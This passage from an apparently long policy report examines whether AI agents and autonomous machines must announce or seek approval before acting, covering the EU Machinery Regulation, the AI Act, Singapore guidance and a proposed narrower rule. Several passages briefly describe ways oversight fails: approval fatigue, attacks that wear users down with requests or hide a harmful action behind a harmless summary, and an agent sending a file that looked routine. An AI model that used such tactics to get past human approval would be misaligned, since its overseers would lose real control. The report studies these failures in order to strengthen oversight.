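The regulation's definitions don't explain "self-evolving", so it is less clear which machines the requirement covers. A robot that keeps learning on the job seems to fit, and an arm that repeats a fixed program doesn't, although either could surprise someone standing beside it. A robot trained with machine learning whose software no longer changes is a harder case.

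The requirement is also weaker than it appears because it is one of several ergonomic principles that manufacturers must take into account to reduce operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress. Another of these principles is to avoid monitoring that requires long concentration, and a later section forbids overloading operators with information. A screen that announced every joint movement would therefore be a poor way to comply. If current technology can't fully achieve an objective in the annex, the manufacturer must come as close as possible.

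Only operators are entitled to this information. The regulation defines operators broadly as people who install, operate, adjust, maintain, clean, repair or move a machine. This includes a technician who cleans a restaurant's delivery robot, but not a customer the robot serves.

### A warning before start-up

Section 1.2.2 of the Machinery Regulation also protects visitors and other bystanders. The operator must be able to make sure from every control position that nobody is in the danger zone, or the control system must prevent the machine from starting while someone is there. If neither is possible, the machine must give a sound or light signal early enough for anyone in the danger zone to leave or prevent the start.

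This specifies the required result but not the length of the warning. Suppose someone is standing 4 metres inside the danger zone of a packing line and takes 2 seconds to notice the signal and react. Walking at a normal pace of 1.4 metres per second, they would be out after about 5 seconds. Someone on crutches who moves at 0.5 metres per second would need 10 seconds, so a 5-second warning would be too short for them unless they could reach a button that stops the start-up.

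The regulation's general principles require manufacturers to first remove hazards as far as possible, then protect people from those that remain, and only then warn about what is left. A manufacturer therefore can't install a buzzer instead of a guard just because the buzzer costs less. This order makes sense because people often miss or misunderstand signals.

The start-up rule doesn't require a warning before each movement after that. For mobile machines, it applies only to reversing, so a warehouse robot can start moving forwards without a signal. Autonomous mobile machines must instead work inside a protected area, detect people and obstacles, or do both, depending on the manufacturer's risk assessment.

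Where relevant, these machines also need a remote supervision function. It must alert a supervisor to current or impending dangers that require intervention, and the machine can't run while the function is off. The supervisor can stop or start the machine or move it to a safe position. This requirement mainly enables oversight, because the alerts cover danger and not the machine's ordinary plans.

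The regulation also requires that self-evolving machines be able to record data about the safety decisions their software makes, and that the data be kept for a year. The only purpose of this data is to show the authorities that the machine complies with the rules, so this provision gives an injured worker no right to see it.

Many autonomous systems fall outside the regulation. It excludes most road vehicles and aircraft, machines for military or police use, and household appliances and computers that come under separate EU electrical rules. Driverless cars and drones have the timing and filing rules described earlier. The regulation doesn't cover coding agents, because they aren't machines, but it can cover software that performs a safety function in a machine. EU countries can't block the sale of machines that manufacturers placed on the EU market under the old rules before 20 January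 2027, so many people will keep working beside older robots.

Technical standards could supply the missing details, such as how early a robot should announce a movement. If a product follows a "harmonised" standard, meaning one recognised by the EU, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), harmonised machinery standards that address AI were not yet available in August 2026. Until they are, each manufacturer must largely decide for itself what counts as adequate notice, so similar robots may behave differently.

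### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), usually called the AI Act, does not generally require notice before an AI system takes an individual action. It does impose the other three duties:

| Duty | Main requirement | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Article 50: people must learn that they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious | 2 August 2026 |
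| Explanation or logging | Article 13: users must be able to interpret the system's output; Article 26: they must keep its logs | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Human oversight | Article 14: people must be able to monitor, override and stop the system; Article 26: those people must be competent | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Announcement | No general requirement | – |

Article 50 of the EU AI Act applies to agents as well as chatbots and voice assistants, according to *EU Finalises Transparency Rules for AI-Generated Content*, a summary of the European Commission's guidelines by the law firm Paul, Weiss. An agent that phones a restaurant to book a table would have to make clear that it is an AI, but Article 50 doesn't require it to check with its user before booking.

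Articles 13, 14 and 26 apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions describing what the system can do, where it is likely to fail and how people can oversee it. These instructions explain how the system works in general but don't give the organisation using it advance notice of specific actions.

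Article 14 comes closer to requiring announcements. The people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it safely. An approval prompt is one way to allow this, but a live monitor with a stop button may also be enough. But if an action takes a fraction of a second and can't be undone, people can override it only if the system asks first. For such actions, "effective" oversight seems to imply prior approval, although the article doesn't state this.

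The act explicitly requires prior approval in one narrow case. When a system identifies people from a distance, for example by their faces, the organisation using it may not act on a match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police, border, migration and asylum work if it would be disproportionate. The system has already made the match by the time the two people review it, so they approve only what the organisation does with it.

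Article 26 requires the people who oversee a system to have competence, training, authority and support, as EdLaw's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows in the text as amended in July 2026. Employers must also inform affected workers before they start using a high-risk system in the workplace, but the system may then make thousands of decisions without advance notice of any of them.

Article 86 gives people affected by certain high-risk decisions a right to an explanation, but only after the decision is made.

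Most coding and email agents are probably not high-risk, so their users can't rely on Article 14 for an approval prompt. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, also relaxed a duty that applies even to agents that aren't high-risk. Companies must still take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee any specific level of it.

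The Digital Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules, which were due to apply that August, because the standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to sensitive uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, and the exemption also covers new units of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

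The Digital Omnibus also took machines out of the AI Act's main high-risk rules to avoid two overlapping sets of requirements. The European Commission has to add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They should strengthen logging and oversight for high-risk AI in machines. The AI Act has no general requirement for systems to announce their actions in advance, so a robot's duty to communicate its plans will probably still depend on the Machinery Regulation's short passage about ergonomics.

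### Guidance for software agents

Guidance written specifically for agents deals with individual actions much more directly. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) review it in a companion report to the *Singapore Consensus*, an agenda for AI safety research with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. Singapore's media and technology regulator advises organisations to require human approval at important checkpoints, especially before sensitive actions. It names four triggers, which could apply to the insurance company's agent as follows:

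- **High-stakes decisions:** the agent wants to reject a large claim.
- **Irreversible actions:** it wants to delete the only copy of a file.
- **Outlier behaviour:** it normally opens ten files a day and now wants to open 5,000.
- **User-defined boundaries:** it wants to contact a customer whom the user has told it to leave alone.

The advice is useful because it focuses people's attention on a few actions, but it depends on how well the software recognises the triggers. In the invoice example from Hossain and colleagues, sending the file looked routine, so a check for outlier behaviour would probably have missed it. A boundary set by the user could have caught it, but only if the software had traced where the file's contents came from.

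The companion report's principle of human oversight is based on the view that people can't approve every action in a long task. Bengio and colleagues recommend matching oversight to an action's risk, sensitivity and reversibility, and relaxing approval requirements for agents that prove reliable.

An agent needs a long record to show that it is reliable. If it completes 500 actions without a serious mistake, and future actions carry the same risk, its rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as about 0.6%, or one in 167, at 95% confidence. That may be good enough for sorting email, but not for deleting customers' records. An update to the model or a new kind of task would make the record less relevant.

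The report also has a "legibility" principle, which is different from legible robot motion. It requires that people can understand how an agent plans, chooses tools and reaches decisions, so it is mostly a duty to explain. Organisations should also decide which consequential decisions an agent flags to users as they occur, which is closer to announcement. Members of China's AI Industry Development Alliance have made a similar voluntary commitment to flag critical operations. A message that arrives as an action occurs may leave no time to stop it.

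The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a framework for managing AI risks that distinguishes explaining how a system works from interpreting what its output means. Neither requires notice of the system's next action. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has also asked companies for information about the security of AI agents, but this request doesn't oblige anyone to ask for approval.

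The replies suggest that companies would resist a rule requiring approval for every action. Bengio and colleagues report that Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity described approval fatigue as a central weakness. Microsoft argued that agents should refer only high-impact or uncertain actions to a person. All three companies have a commercial interest in agents that interrupt people less, but the experiments described earlier support their main point.

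### The case for a general duty

Lawmakers could go further and require every autonomous system to announce its consequential actions in advance. The main benefit would be contestability, meaning that people could object in time to change the outcome. Suppose a city's software is about to stop someone's housing benefit because it has confused them with another person of the same name. With a week's notice, they can prove their identity before the payments stop. If the city explains the decision only afterwards, they may get the money back, but they may already have missed a rent payment.

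The argument for advance notice is stronger when the damage can't be repaired, as with a deleted photo collection or a crushed hand, because an apology and a complete log afterward don't undo the loss.

A general duty would also help people who are not a company's customers, such as a user's colleague whose files are in a shared folder or a visitor standing next to a robot. Companies have some reason to give customers useful prompts, because customers can switch to another product, but they have less reason to inform these other people. With a legal duty, protection would also no longer depend on whether a company had switched approval prompts off by default.

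### The case against it

The most serious objection is that users could come to approve actions without checking them. A law that measured compliance by the number of approval prompts would be easy to obey but would protect few people, since Anthropic's testers stopped only about one dangerous command in seven. Attackers could also exploit routine approval. Bengio and colleagues describe Google DeepMind research on possible attacks that wear users down with requests or hide a harmful action behind a harmless-looking summary.

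A general duty could also shift blame to users, because if the law requires a prompt and the user clicks "allow", the company can point to the click when something goes wrong. Mitchell and colleagues argue that users already bear almost the entire burden of overseeing agents and often lack the tools to do it well. They also point out that existing rules rarely address whether an overseer can realistically meet the demands of each decision. Careless approvals may also affect future agents, because developers often train models on human feedback.

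Delay is a minor problem for most tasks, but some tasks can't tolerate it. An agent that asks for permission at one in the morning may lose seven hours waiting for an answer, which is annoying but usually harmless. A car about to hit a child can't wait at all. Advance notice can also cause harm if it goes to the person the system is trying to stop. A bank that warned a suspected thief before freezing an account would give them time to empty it.

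These objections are persuasive against a duty that covers every action, but less so against one limited to serious or irreversible actions. Fatigue is a reason to ask about fewer actions, but systems should still ask before deleting someone's only copy of a file. The risk of shifting blame depends on who is liable after a user approves an action, and the law can settle that separately.

### Writing a narrower rule

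A requirement to "obtain appropriate human approval" would leave most of the difficult choices to the company. A more precise rule would specify which actions it covers, when people are told, what they see and how well the arrangement has to work. For the insurance company's agent, it might look like this:

| Element | Possible requirement |
|---|---|
| Actions | Permanently deleting data, making payments and sharing private information outside the company |
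| Timing | The agent waits for an answer, and silence counts as refusal |
| Content | What will change, who is affected and whether anyone can undo it |
| Effectiveness | In realistic tests, people stop at least 80% of harmful actions and refuse no more than 10% of harmless ones |

The rule should define actions by their effects, so that it covers an agent that deletes files with a script. Exempting actions that are easy to reverse would also give companies a reason to build good undo functions. Bengio and colleagues cite a Google Cloud proposal to group an agent's actions so that people can undo each group at once. This would make it simple to undo a set of file changes, but it would not help after someone has read a leaked document.

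Requiring the system to wait for an answer suits these actions, but a rule for more urgent ones could let it proceed unless someone objects within a set period, with an exception for emergencies. The length of that period should depend on how long the slowest likely receiver needs, as in the packing-line example. For a decision about someone's benefits, the notice also has to reach the person affected, because the employee running the software may not know that it has identified the wrong person.

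A rule on content should also require binding and a description that software generates from the action itself. Otherwise, a company could comply by sending a clear but false message.

Effectiveness is the hardest part to regulate, but also the best protection against empty prompts. Measuring it from real mistakes would be slow. If one action in 1,000 is harmful, regulators would need to observe about 100,000 actions to see 100 harmful ones. Planted errors, described earlier, would give results sooner, but they should be rare because reviewers who expect one every few minutes will be unusually alert.

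The number of tests also matters. If a company plants 100 harmful requests, each with a different reviewer, the reviewers must stop at least 87 to show with 95% confidence that people catch at least 80% of such requests. If it plants only 20, they must stop all of them.

The 80% and 10% figures are examples, and regulators should set stricter limits for actions that can do more damage. Small companies may struggle to run such tests, so the developer could test the standard prompt and each company could check its own staff less often. If an approval process failed the test, the company would have to rely on a better safeguard, such as removing the agent's access to the files or using an automatic check that had passed the same test. Until it did, the company should remain responsible for the agent's actions even if a user had clicked to approve them.
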